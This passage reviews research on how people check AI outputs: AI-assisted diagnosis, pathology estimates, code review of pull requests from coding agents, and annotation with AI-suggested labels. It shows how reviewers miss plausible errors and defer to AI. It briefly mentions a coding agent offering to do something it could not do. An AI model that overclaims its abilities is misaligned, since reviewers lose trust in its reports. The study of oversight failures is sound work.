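Edwards and Smith say that a challenged belief, rather than a violated expectation, triggers the search. Their students knew they would read an argument from each side, so the arguments weren't unexpected. But some arguments conflicted with what the students believed was the right answer, and that is the kind of surprise that matters for a reviewer. This is therefore a closer test than the saliva strip experiment, but it still mixes belief with desire, since people who think the death penalty is wrong usually also want it abolished.

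Nobody planted a flaw in the arguments, so the experiment can't show whether the extra reading helped. The students were searching for objections, which is only part of checking whether a claim is true. Familiarity may also explain some of the difference in reading time, because people have usually seen the arguments for their own side before. Edwards and Smith think this is unlikely to be the main cause, but they did not measure familiarity.

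### An AI that agrees or disagrees with a diagnosis

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest match to the first half of the test. The study gave 81 members of the public eight short descriptions of symptoms each, for 648 trials in total. Participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a scripted recommendation, presented as coming from an AI, and chose again. The software randomly selected four of the eight cases in which the recommendation would agree with the participant's first choice, and it contradicted that choice in the other four.

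| | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to the second choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Trials in which the participant changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Mean change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |

People clearly took longer to decide after a contradiction. A few very long trials, including one of 172 seconds, inflate the raw averages, and the software could not detect whether those participants were thinking or had looked away. A statistical model that allows for such outliers estimates that decisions took 2.6 seconds without a contradiction and 4.7 seconds with one, about 1.8 times as long.

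The timer started after the recommendation had finished playing, and the study gave participants no sources to consult. Participants therefore spent the extra two or three seconds mostly deciding whom to believe. Some of the difference may arise only because a person who agrees with the AI just has to pick the same option again.

Participants spent extra time on the 324 trials in which the AI contradicted them. They switched to its diagnosis in 148 of these and kept their own in the other 176. A manager who saw only the decision times might conclude that these reviewers were scrutinising the AI's surprising answers, when they deferred to the AI in nearly half the cases. We don't know whether they were right to defer, because Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not score the diagnoses for correctness and no clinician had validated the cases.

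The average fall in confidence after contradiction, 0.09 points, is hard to interpret because it combines two groups. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that this tiny fall and the large rise after agreement point to confirmation bias, since simple deference would have moved confidence about equally in both directions. But people who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points of confidence. Those who switched ended up 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one, so their belief in the old one must have fallen a good deal.

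The researchers also repeated the comparison using only trials in which people kept their diagnosis and found a similar gap of about one point. But this comparison excludes the people whom the contradiction persuaded most, because they had switched. A rise in confidence after agreement can also be reasonable if the AI's opinion carries any information. The results show that people responded very differently to agreement and contradiction, but not that they gave too little weight to contradiction.

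Participants heard half of the recommendations in a human-like voice and half in a machine-like one. The type of voice made no detectable difference to any of the three measures. About 85% of participants were under 35, and the researchers did not preregister the study.

### When the expert and the AI make the same mistake

Agreement between a reviewer and an AI is most dangerous when both are wrong. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied this in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* with 28 pathology experts, most with at least 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a routine task on which specialists often disagree. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with help from a real AI model that was accurate on about half of them.

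The researchers selected cases in which the expert's estimate was more than five percentage points off both with and without the AI. They modelled the final estimate as a mixture of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's estimate. When the AI's estimate was close to the expert's and wrong in the same direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the AI's estimate was more than 15 points away from the expert's, the weights were 0.43 for the AI and 0.47 for the expert. Confidence averaged 3.87 out of 5 in the cases of shared error and 3.24 in the others.

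The experts relied on the AI more, and felt more confident, when it repeated their own mistake. They may have been partly justified, as Koehler's scientists may have been, because advice close to one's own estimate is usually more credible than advice far from it. The experts had no way of knowing that agreement would mislead them in these cases.

These figures do not show how often experts correct an error they share with the AI, because Rosbach and colleagues included only final estimates that were still wrong. An experiment by Rosenbacke, which they describe, comes closer to measuring this. Doctors judged the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI, and almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it. These cases made up two thirds of all errors in the study.

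Rosbach and colleagues limited the time experts had to check, though they did not measure how hard the experts checked. For half of the images, a ten-second countdown ran and the picture blurred before the countdown ended. Under this time pressure, the experts moved closer to the AI's figure overall, with their average rising from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). Their tendency to follow the AI more closely when its figure was near their first estimate weakened slightly, although the researchers had expected it to strengthen. This difference is small and comes from two separately fitted models, but it gives no sign that extra time made experts less partial to advice that matched their own view.

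### What twenty minutes of research achieved

Recchia and colleagues' experiment with freelancers is informative because everyone made a serious effort. Each of the 106 participants spent about 16 hours on research, at 20 minutes for each of 48 questions. Participants who received no other help were right 74% of the time, and they would have done about as well by accepting every answer unread, since the AI was right 75% of the time.

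In the same experiment, the odds that this group gave to the correct answer roughly doubled while they did their research, but their confidence in the AI's wrong answers rose too. Since three quarters of the AI's answers were right, even a general rise in trust would have improved the average. Anyone who evaluates a review process by reviewers' confidence in correct outputs could mistake growing trust in the AI for successful checking.

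The other half of the participants also received guidance on what to check. For each answer, the same AI wrote six research questions meant to help a reader test it. This group was right 73% of the time, so the guidance did not help. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%), but the second wave showed no such difference. Recchia and colleagues had designed the study to detect an improvement of about four correct answers out of 48, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

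The quality of the guidance explains part of this. For the 12 questions that the AI got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-specialist towards the right answer, rising to 55% among those the AI had marked as high priority. Following these suggestions could also make an answer look better supported than it was. One participant looked up each suggestion in turn and reported that the "AI answer aligned with my research", although the answer was wrong.

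In a smaller preliminary experiment, human involvement also added no accuracy. The 192 participants each chatted with an older model about four questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who used it were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw the model argue for both possible answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

These results seem to conflict with the 2022 finding by Bowman and colleagues that people working with a model outscored both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues' explanation is that people answered when they knew and otherwise deferred to the model, which requires no checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the other 60, for an expected score of 55. A model gets 65 right, with the same success rate on both groups of questions. If the person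 answers the 40 and uses the model's answers for the other 60, the pair gets 79 right. Suppose instead that a better model gets 85 right, including all 40 that the person knows. The pair then also gets 85, and the person catches none of the model's 15 errors.

When Bowman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model, fewer messages again went with right answers on factual questions. This pattern did not appear on a reading test about long stories, which participants could not finish in the five minutes they had. Few of them could have known the answers already, so checking only surprising answers would not have worked. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since the two tests differ in other ways.

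### From surprise to effort to detection

The claim that surprise leads people to catch errors assumes that surprise makes them put in more effort and that this effort finds errors. Each of the main experiments tests only part of this claim.

| Experiment | What varied | Effort | Were errors scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto and Lopez | Whether the result was good or bad news | Waiting time | No |
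| Edwards and Smith | Whether the argument fitted the reader's belief | Reading time, thoughts listed | No |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Whether the AI agreed with the person's answer | Time to the second choice | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | How close the AI was to the expert's estimate | Not measured | Yes |
| Recchia and colleagues | Whether the AI was right, and whether guidance was given | About 20 minutes for every answer | Yes |

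Good evidence shows that people spend more time on claims that conflict with what they believe. Edwards and Smith found this with written arguments, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found it with AI advice, and a similar effect appeared in the saliva test with unwelcome news. But these experiments measured how many seconds people spent reading or deciding, so they do not show that a surprised reviewer opens more sources or runs more tests, although that seems likely when those checks are easy to do.

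The evidence that more effort catches more errors is mixed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people given 25 seconds disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people given 10. The freelancers had 20 minutes and still ended up no more accurate than the AI. Both results make sense if a little time is enough to notice an obvious mistake but no amount of time makes up for missing expertise. In *When calculators lie*, a study of students whose calculators gave wrong answers, students who were better with numbers were more likely to become suspicious, while adding a delay made no difference.

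What people look for also matters. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study in which 13% of psychiatrists searched mainly for information that supported their first diagnosis. This made them more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis. Someone measuring effort from a log of sources opened would have counted these one-sided searches as effort.

Ferman and Finamor's experiment directly links surprise to detection, and it is the best evidence that surprise can prompt checking that catches errors. But the effect was modest, and most applicants missed the trap either way.

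It is also well established that people rarely question an answer that matches their own. Röthlingshöfer's participants changed their diagnosis in only 4 of 324 trials after the AI agreed with them. It is still an assumption that they would have caught more of the errors they shared with the AI if they had checked its answers as hard when it agreed with them as when it disagreed. The freelancers came closest to doing that, and they became more confident in wrong answers.

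## Reviewing code written by AI

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge one answer at a time. Programmers make the same kind of judgement about longer, messier material when they review code. A person or an AI *coding agent* submits a change as a *pull request*, which contains a description, the lines added and removed (the *diff*), and usually some tests. Automated checks, known as continuous integration (CI), build the program and run the tests. Reviewers then read the diff, comment on particular lines, and either approve the change or ask for revisions. Once they approve it, someone merges it into the shared program.

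A pull request can surprise a reviewer by failing a test, having an odd design, using a library that nobody on the team knows, or changing 40 files when the task seemed to need two. A reviewer can notice all of these within a minute or two, before working out whether the code is correct.

### How reviewers form expectations

In *Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025), ten experienced reviewers thought aloud while reviewing 25 real pull requests. In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer gathered background from sources such as the title and description before inspecting the code, and often formed an expectation of what the code should look like. One reviewer read the title of a change that added a counter, guessed that the author would count events per request and log them, and later found that the code did this.

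Reviewers then compared the code with what they had expected, and sometimes also with an ideal version. A match could be enough for approval. One reviewer said a change was "pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it". Another explained that reviews went more smoothly when the team had agreed on the solution beforehand, because the reviewer then only had to check whether the code matched it.

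On larger changes, reviewers also sorted the code by how hard it was to review. They considered complex logic and parallel processing hard, and tests, documentation, established patterns and small logic changes easy. One said that little could go wrong in a single line. Another said they trusted the automated tests when a pull request was very big. Reviewers ran or tried out the changed software themselves in only four of the 25 reviews.

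Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues did not count missed defects, so the reviews may have been good. The participants were mostly senior developers whom others had recommended, and Lijo's model supports spending less time on code that is less likely to be wrong. But their easy group includes several places where a mistake can look normal.

### A wrong boundary in familiar code

Suppose an online shop accepts returns up to and including the 30th day after delivery. Someone asks a coding agent to "let customers return items for 30 days after delivery", and the agent submits a pull request that contains this function and test:

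```python
def can_return(days_since_delivery):
    return days_since_delivery < 30

def test_can_return():
    assert can_return(10)
    assert can_return(29)
    assert not can_return(30)
    assert not can_return(45)
```

Each `assert` line gives a condition that must hold for the test to pass. The agent has also used an unfamiliar library to count the days. The reviewer spends 15 minutes reading the library's documentation and checking how it handles time zones, and finds nothing wrong. The function takes ten seconds to read. All the tests pass, so the reviewer approves the change, and the shop starts refusing customers on day 30.

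The function should have used `<= 30`. The agent read "for 30 days" as excluding the last day and based the test on the same reading. A coverage report, which measures how much of the code the tests run, would show 100% for this function. The test also checks the boundary, so it looks more thorough than most.

Trying a few more values would probably not help. Between day 1 and day 60, the function gives the wrong answer only on day 30, so a reviewer who tries five different days at random has about an 8% chance of picking it. Even a reviewer who tried day 30 would think the refusal was correct if they had read the request as the agent did. The shop's returns policy would show whether the refusal is correct, but the policy isn't in the diff.

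The faulty test can also make the error harder to fix later. If another programmer corrects the function, the test for day 30 will fail. That failure will surprise the next reviewer, so they will examine the correction closely and may reject it because it "breaks" a test that has passed for months.

Reviewers often have too little information to rule out this kind of error. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a reviewer who sees a compact diff with passing tests, but may not be able to tell from the available record whether those tests exercised the relevant behaviour.

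### What reviewers say they do

Many reviewers say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. About three quarters of them had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. When asked to compare the two directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes, 27.6% said about the same, and 11.3% said less.

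| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Asks for specific evidence if a doubt remains | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approves and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

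For complicated logic, respondents selected about as many checking methods for AI-written code as for human-written code (an average of 2.90 against 3.03, a difference that could easily be chance), but the mix of methods differed. For AI-written code, more respondents said they would run or inspect tests (65.0%, against 52.1% for human-written code) or rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5%, against 11.1%), and fewer said they would ask for clarification.

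Some people described the problem in the returns example. Of the 158 people who said AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong, and 16% mentioned weak or misleading tests and explanations. The most common complaint, at 41%, was that the AI did not know the project's context and constraints.

The survey by Rahman and colleagues is evidence of what reviewers say, and its design may exaggerate the contrast between their answers about AI-written and human-written code. Each question about AI-written code followed the matching question about human-written code on the same page, which encouraged respondents to answer differently. They may also have been thinking of larger or riskier changes when they answered about AI.

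*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for changes that had already passed CI. In all eight categories of work, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation. The gap was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower and 21 rated it higher. It was smallest for added tests, where 81 rated it lower and 39 rated it higher. Respondents again answered the question about AI second, so these differences are upper bounds on the effect of authorship. If the ranking is right, though, reviewers are least wary of AI authorship in tests, the part of the pull request that hid the mistake about day 30.

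These surveys were about distrust of AI, which is different from asymmetric scrutiny. A reviewer who checked every AI-written change more carefully would catch more errors in expected outputs too. But the question about blocking concerned only code the reviewer already doubted. The returns function raises no doubt, so a reviewer who blocked every doubtful change could still approve the function. Reasoning through the critical cases wouldn't help either if the reviewer had the wrong answer for day 30.

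### What happens when reviewers know that AI wrote the code

Experiments can test whether an AI label changes behaviour, but their results are less consistent than the survey answers. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues asked 385 developers to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. They varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the label named a human or an AI as the source, and whether the revision was correct.

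The label had no statistically supported effect on how often developers accepted wrong revisions or rejected correct ones. This result does not support the idea that reviewers become much stricter when they see a label, though it does not prove that labels make no difference. Developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex.

Singh and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that complex code increases mental load and uncertainty, which leads reviewers to rely on shortcuts and whatever suggestion is available. Reviewers may also not know what to expect from complex code, so a wrong revision may not surprise them. Difficulty can therefore make a reviewer less critical, even when the code looks unusual.

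A smaller laboratory study did find that knowing the code's source affected developers' behaviour. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 participants three Java programs containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. They told half the participants where the code came from and tracked everyone's eye movements and actions in the editor. The informed group searched more, repaired the code better and reported a higher workload. Participants in the other group often didn't realise that AI had written the code.

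The different tasks may explain the different results. Tang and colleagues asked people to validate and repair code, with 20 minutes for each program, so a suspicious participant had a reason to keep searching and time to do it. Singh's developers only had to accept or reject the revision. Tang's participants were also mostly students, and 12 had just finished an introductory Java course. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes with a machine label slightly less often, but the experiment concerned an automated repair tool that predated modern language models.

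One of Tang's programs shows why extra suspicion may help with some errors more than others. The code for a zoo gave a lion feathers instead of fur and set the wrong default conservation status. A careful reader will notice the feathers, but the status looks normal unless the reader knows it should be "Vulnerable" or checks the instructions. Rahman and colleagues make the related point that a record of how code was produced can't by itself show that anyone checked its behaviour against the project's requirements.

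### What the records of real projects show

Public repositories contain much larger samples, though they record only what people write down. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It also compares agents with people in repositories where both submitted pull requests.

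| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, repositories with both | People, repositories with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The 61.4% figure shows that for most of the AI-written pull requests submitted, nobody could later confirm from the comments that a person had checked the code. It is not the share of AI-written changes that entered software without human review, because Duma and colleagues do not report how many of the unreviewed pull requests the projects merged, and a maintainer may have read and approved a change without commenting.

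The choice of repositories explains much of the figure. In repositories that did not have both agent and human authors, about 74% of agent pull requests had no recorded review and only about 10% had any human participation. In repositories that had both, human participation was almost the same for agent and human pull requests. This seems inconsistent with a general tendency to check AI-written code more, although a reviewer could apply a stricter standard without commenting on more pull requests. Duma and colleagues also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

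The number of comments is also a poor measure of checking, because a long discussion may contain little evaluation. In repositories with pull requests from both people and AI agents, 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. The researchers put most other comments in a category that includes both detailed criticism and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

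*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects. Only 6,519 began with a person reviewing agent-written code. These averaged about two comments each, 11.8% more than the 1.76 in conversations where people reviewed human-written code.

This could be a sign of extra scrutiny, but the count includes the agent's replies. Coding agents tend to answer when a person comments, and sometimes the answer only creates more work. In one conversation, an agent offered to do something it couldn't do, and the reviewer had to sort out the confusion. Relative to the amount of code, human reviewers' first comments were about as long on AI-written code as on human-written code.

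The content of those first comments differed more. Questions about what the change was for or why the author had made it accounted for 31% of first comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. Reviewers in Rahman's survey also said they would ask for clarification less often about AI-generated code, and one explained that "there's no author intent to appeal to". Asking "Does day 30 count?" would expose the error in the returns function. If reviewers ask agents fewer questions like this, they lose one way of finding a mistaken assumption in code that looks right.

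The data from the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied can't show how often that happens. They include only review conversations, so changes that reviewers approved without comment are missing.

### Earlier research on testers and reviewers

Researchers studied confirmation bias in software work long before coding agents existed. In 1994, Barbee Teasley and colleagues reported a *positive test bias* in software testing. Testers mostly tried inputs the program was supposed to handle and neglected those it was supposed to reject. Greater expertise and more complete specifications weakened the bias but did not remove it.

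This habit would miss the error in the returns function. Every day on which the function allows a return is a valid return day, so tests on those days would all pass. The error appears only on days when the function refuses a return. Testing those days isn't enough, as the agent's test for day 30 shows, because the tester also has to know the right answer from a source other than the code.

Gul Calikli and Ayse Bener later tried to measure this bias in individual programmers, using reasoning puzzles based on the psychologist Peter Wason's work. In these puzzles, people look for a hidden rule and tend to try only examples that fit their first guess. In a 2013 paper, they used the scores to predict which parts of software from two companies contained defects. The scores had some predictive value, but the study was correlational, so it can't show that the bias caused the defects.

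In 2020, Spadini and colleagues ran an experiment with 85 developers to test whether existing comments on a pull request influence the next reviewer. When a comment pointed out a type of bug that reviewers don't usually look for, participants were more likely to find another bug of that type and no less likely to find other bugs. A comment can therefore make a reviewer look for something that would otherwise have seemed unremarkable.

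Later work suggests that this help has limits. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of programs with planted problems, and some of the reviews started from an automatically written one. Developers who had the automatic review concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save time. Unlike Spadini's comment, which named a type of bug to look for, the automatic comments mostly pointed to places in the code.

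### Which defects get through

Some defects pass because the code looks as the reviewer expected. Others pass because the reviewer is overloaded or can't follow the code.

| Defect | Why a reviewer may miss it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary or default value in a familiar pattern | The code matches the reviewer's expectation | Observation of reviewers and survey comments |
| Test that repeats the code's wrong assumption | A passing test looks like independent support | Survey comments |
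| Change that ignores a project rule or duplicates existing code | Nothing in the diff looks wrong | Survey comments |
| Wrong revision to complex code | The reviewer can't easily work out what is correct | Experiment with 385 developers |
| Defect in one of the last files shown | Attention falls during the review | Experiment and repository data |
| Defect spread across several parts of a change | The reviewer must remember how the parts fit together | Experiment with 50 developers |

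The evidence is better for complexity and workload. Singh's experiment varied complexity directly. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fregnan and colleagues in which reviewers left fewer comments on later files and were worse at finding defects in the files they saw last. *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance* proposed that larger and more complex changes increase mental load. In its experiment, developers were more effective on smaller changes. Working memory was linked to finding only certain kinds of defect, mainly those spread over several places.

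The evidence on whether reviewers miss more defects when nothing looks odd is mostly indirect. Reviewers say that plausible errors get past them, and one was heard approving a change because it matched expectations, but neither observation shows how often this happens. A direct test would put the same defect into two changes of equal size and complexity and vary only whether its effect looked odd. Ferman and Finamor ran such a test with a data task and found a modest difference, but none of the code-review experiments discussed here made this comparison.

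The distinction affects what a team should change. Limiting the size of pull requests is a reasonable response to overload, but it wouldn't help with the returns function, which is already two lines long. Even for larger changes, splitting them up may not be enough. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), an experiment with 28 developers, reviewers reported fewer false problems when a change was split up, but they did not find more real defects.

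The two causes can also act together. A reviewer with half an hour for a large pull request may spend most of it on a strange design or an unfamiliar library, and then have to skim everything that looks normal. In the returns example, the reviewer spent 15 minutes checking a library that worked, then ten seconds on the broken function.

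## Correcting AI-suggested labels and rating AI answers

Code reviewers can run the program, but people who label data often have only the item, the instructions and their own judgement. To train or test an AI system, developers need many examples with known answers, such as comments marked as abusive or harmless, and they pay *annotators* to supply those answers. In *pre-annotation*, an AI system proposes a label first, and the annotator confirms or corrects it.

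Accepting a wrong suggestion is called *undercorrection*, and it produces an escaped error. Changing a correct suggestion is called *overcorrection*, and it is a form of wrongful rejection. Researchers usually report both as rates, so an annotator who accepts everything has an undercorrection rate of 100% and an overcorrection rate of zero.

Annotators usually see the AI's suggestion before they have judged the item themselves, so a plausible suggestion is unlikely to surprise them. Some projects, such as the one described in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), show the suggestion only after the annotator has made a first judgement.

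### Checking emissions figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked each statement correct or incorrect. Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, except those from the electricity it buys. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, basing the errors on the kinds of mistake language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the right answers.

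The first three tables were part of a separate test, so the results come from the other seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

| Error in the suggestion | Share of annotators who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented value | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Value that broke the definitions | 31% |

An annotator can catch an invented value by noticing that it isn't in the table. A value from the wrong year is in the table, but under the wrong heading. A value that breaks the definitions may be exactly where the annotator expects it and be wrong only because of a rule, such as one requiring the figure to cover the whole company. Annotators didn't have to memorize the rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen, but they did have to understand them.

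Suppose a batch contains 100 errors: 25 invented values, 25 wrong years, 25 wrong scopes and 25 broken definitions. At these catch rates, reviewers miss about 33 errors, 17 of them broken definitions. Review removes about two thirds of the errors, but broken definitions, the hardest kind to catch, make up about half of those that remain, up from a quarter.

The same lack of knowledge also led people to reject correct suggestions. Only 21% of annotators accepted the correct suggestion for a table from BlackBerry. Recognising that it was right required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. More suspicion might have helped with the broken definitions, but it would have lowered this acceptance rate further.

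Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on correct ones. They also averaged 55 seconds whether their own verdict was right or wrong. If errors had generally made people check more carefully, the wrong suggestions should have taken longer.

This counts against a simple link between error and effort, but it doesn't directly test asymmetric scrutiny. Beck and colleagues did not record what annotators expected, and the wrong and correct suggestions came with different tables, so differences in difficulty could have hidden a difference in effort. The task also required people to find each figure in the table, which made it harder to accept a suggestion without checking it. No group worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes people would have made unaided.

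Annotators' total time had almost no correlation with their accuracy. But after adjusting for annotators' characteristics and attitudes, the researchers found that slower annotators were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions.

### Attitudes, early errors and incentives

About 1,230 of the annotators had answered a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more positive attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. This pattern remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Annotators who had not taken the questionnaire, more than half of the total, performed much like the enthusiasts.

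Scepticism had an advantage in this experiment because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. A sceptic who catches an extra 5% of wrong suggestions and rejects an extra 2% of correct ones would be more accurate when most suggestions are wrong. In the running example, where 900 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, the same sceptic would catch five more errors but reject 18 more correct outputs, so accuracy would fall. The extra scepticism could still be worthwhile if the errors that escape review are serious enough.

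Half the annotators saw three correct suggestions first, and the other half saw three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. They may have judged each table afresh, or they may have missed some of the early errors, which then couldn't lower their trust. By contrast, *Pre-annotation Matters*, by Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, found that people labelling the grammar of an Alsatian dialect adapted their correction effort to how good the suggestions seemed. Three tables may be too few for annotators to adapt in this way.

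The researchers also offered half the annotators a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 payment, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The offer did not improve accuracy. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, but annotators would not have learned the definitions from a larger one.

In *Bias in the Loop*, half the annotators had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it wrong. Annotators who had to supply corrections missed more errors but rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but accuracy did not differ in the adjusted analysis. These results are more mixed than the abstract suggests, since it presents the requirement as harmful because it reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong suggestions.

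The extra work therefore seems to have made people less willing to reject anything. Even when accuracy is equal, this can be a worse result if a missed error does much more harm than a wrongful rejection. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person report errors and another correct them, so that reporting an error doesn't create more work for the person who reports it.

### Picking up the machine's mistakes

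Reviewing suggestions can also change which mistakes people make. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) had two annotators hand-label the words in 50 English sentences by part of speech, such as noun or adjective. The annotators later corrected machine suggestions for the same sentences, half from a program that was 96.4% accurate and half from one that was 81.6% accurate.

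| | By hand | Correcting the better program | By hand | Correcting the weaker program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate annotator | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less accurate annotator | 94.1% | 97.1% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The suggestions helped the less accurate annotator, especially when they were good. They did not help the other annotator, whose errors with the weaker program were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to a lapse in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated more when working by hand, but felt they were also more likely to overlook things that way.

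Suggestions also saved time. With the better program, each annotator needed about 2.5 minutes for ten sentences, compared with 7.5 and 11.5 minutes by hand.

The more accurate annotator's mistakes were fairly random without suggestions but more systematic with suggestions from the better program. The typical mistake was labeling a past participle as an adjective, which the program also tended to do. This annotator seems to have picked up the error from the program, having rarely made it by hand but made it four times in 25 sentences when correcting the program's labels. The other annotator also made it four times when correcting, but had already made it nine times in 50 sentences by hand.

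The two annotators also agreed more closely when they used the better program. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.983, compared with 0.947 when they annotated by hand. Some of the increase reflects real improvement, since the less accurate annotator got better. But two people also agree when they accept the same wrong suggestion. Teams often use agreement as evidence of quality, and with pre-annotation it can partly measure how closely the annotators followed the program's suggestions.

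This experiment was tiny, and seeing the same sentences twice may have helped the annotators, so it is best read as an early demonstration of the pattern. In practice, a majority vote among several annotators removes many random mistakes, but it does little against a mistake they all picked up from the same suggestion.

### When suggestions change the answer key

Many labeling tasks have no definite right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara studied such tasks in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), using 410 annotators and excerpts from recorded community conversations. In the main task, five annotators read each of 200 excerpts about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust or advice from family. A theme counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

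A majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested when they couldn't see its suggestions, and 81–87% when they could, depending on how the screen presented them. The share of suggested themes that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%.

The suggestions did not save time. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt and assisted ones took 66 to 79 seconds, although they also had to rate the suggestions. Assisted annotators felt more confident and said they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unaided annotators.

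This is not strictly undercorrection, because nobody knows which themes were right, and GPT-4 may have noticed some that unaided annotators overlooked. The reviewed labels become a problem when a team uses them to test the AI that suggested them. GPT-4's output had an average F1 score of 0.47 when measured against the unaided labels. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels.) The same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama, another language model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

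AI-suggested labels can also change research findings. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people said they based their vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive. With GPT-4's suggestions, annotators found 19, and the motive tied for second most common. A health department could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels, even though people had reviewed every label.

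Reviewers can edit AI suggestions frequently and still be influenced by them in this way. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators marked normal and abnormal segments in ambiguous videos, starting from segments that an AI had proposed. They left only 24% of the proposed segments unchanged and moved the start or end of 65%, but they never deleted one. They may have been refining the AI's division of a video when they would have divided it differently on their own.

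### Showing the evidence or the verdict

An AI suggestion can include a verdict, an explanation, a confidence score and supporting evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which of these elements people rely on too much. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

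When the AI fact-checker was right, raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right more often than unaided raters (79% against 71%). When it was wrong, the two groups did about equally well (64% against 62%). Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when it was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The researchers had warned raters in several places that the material could be misleading.

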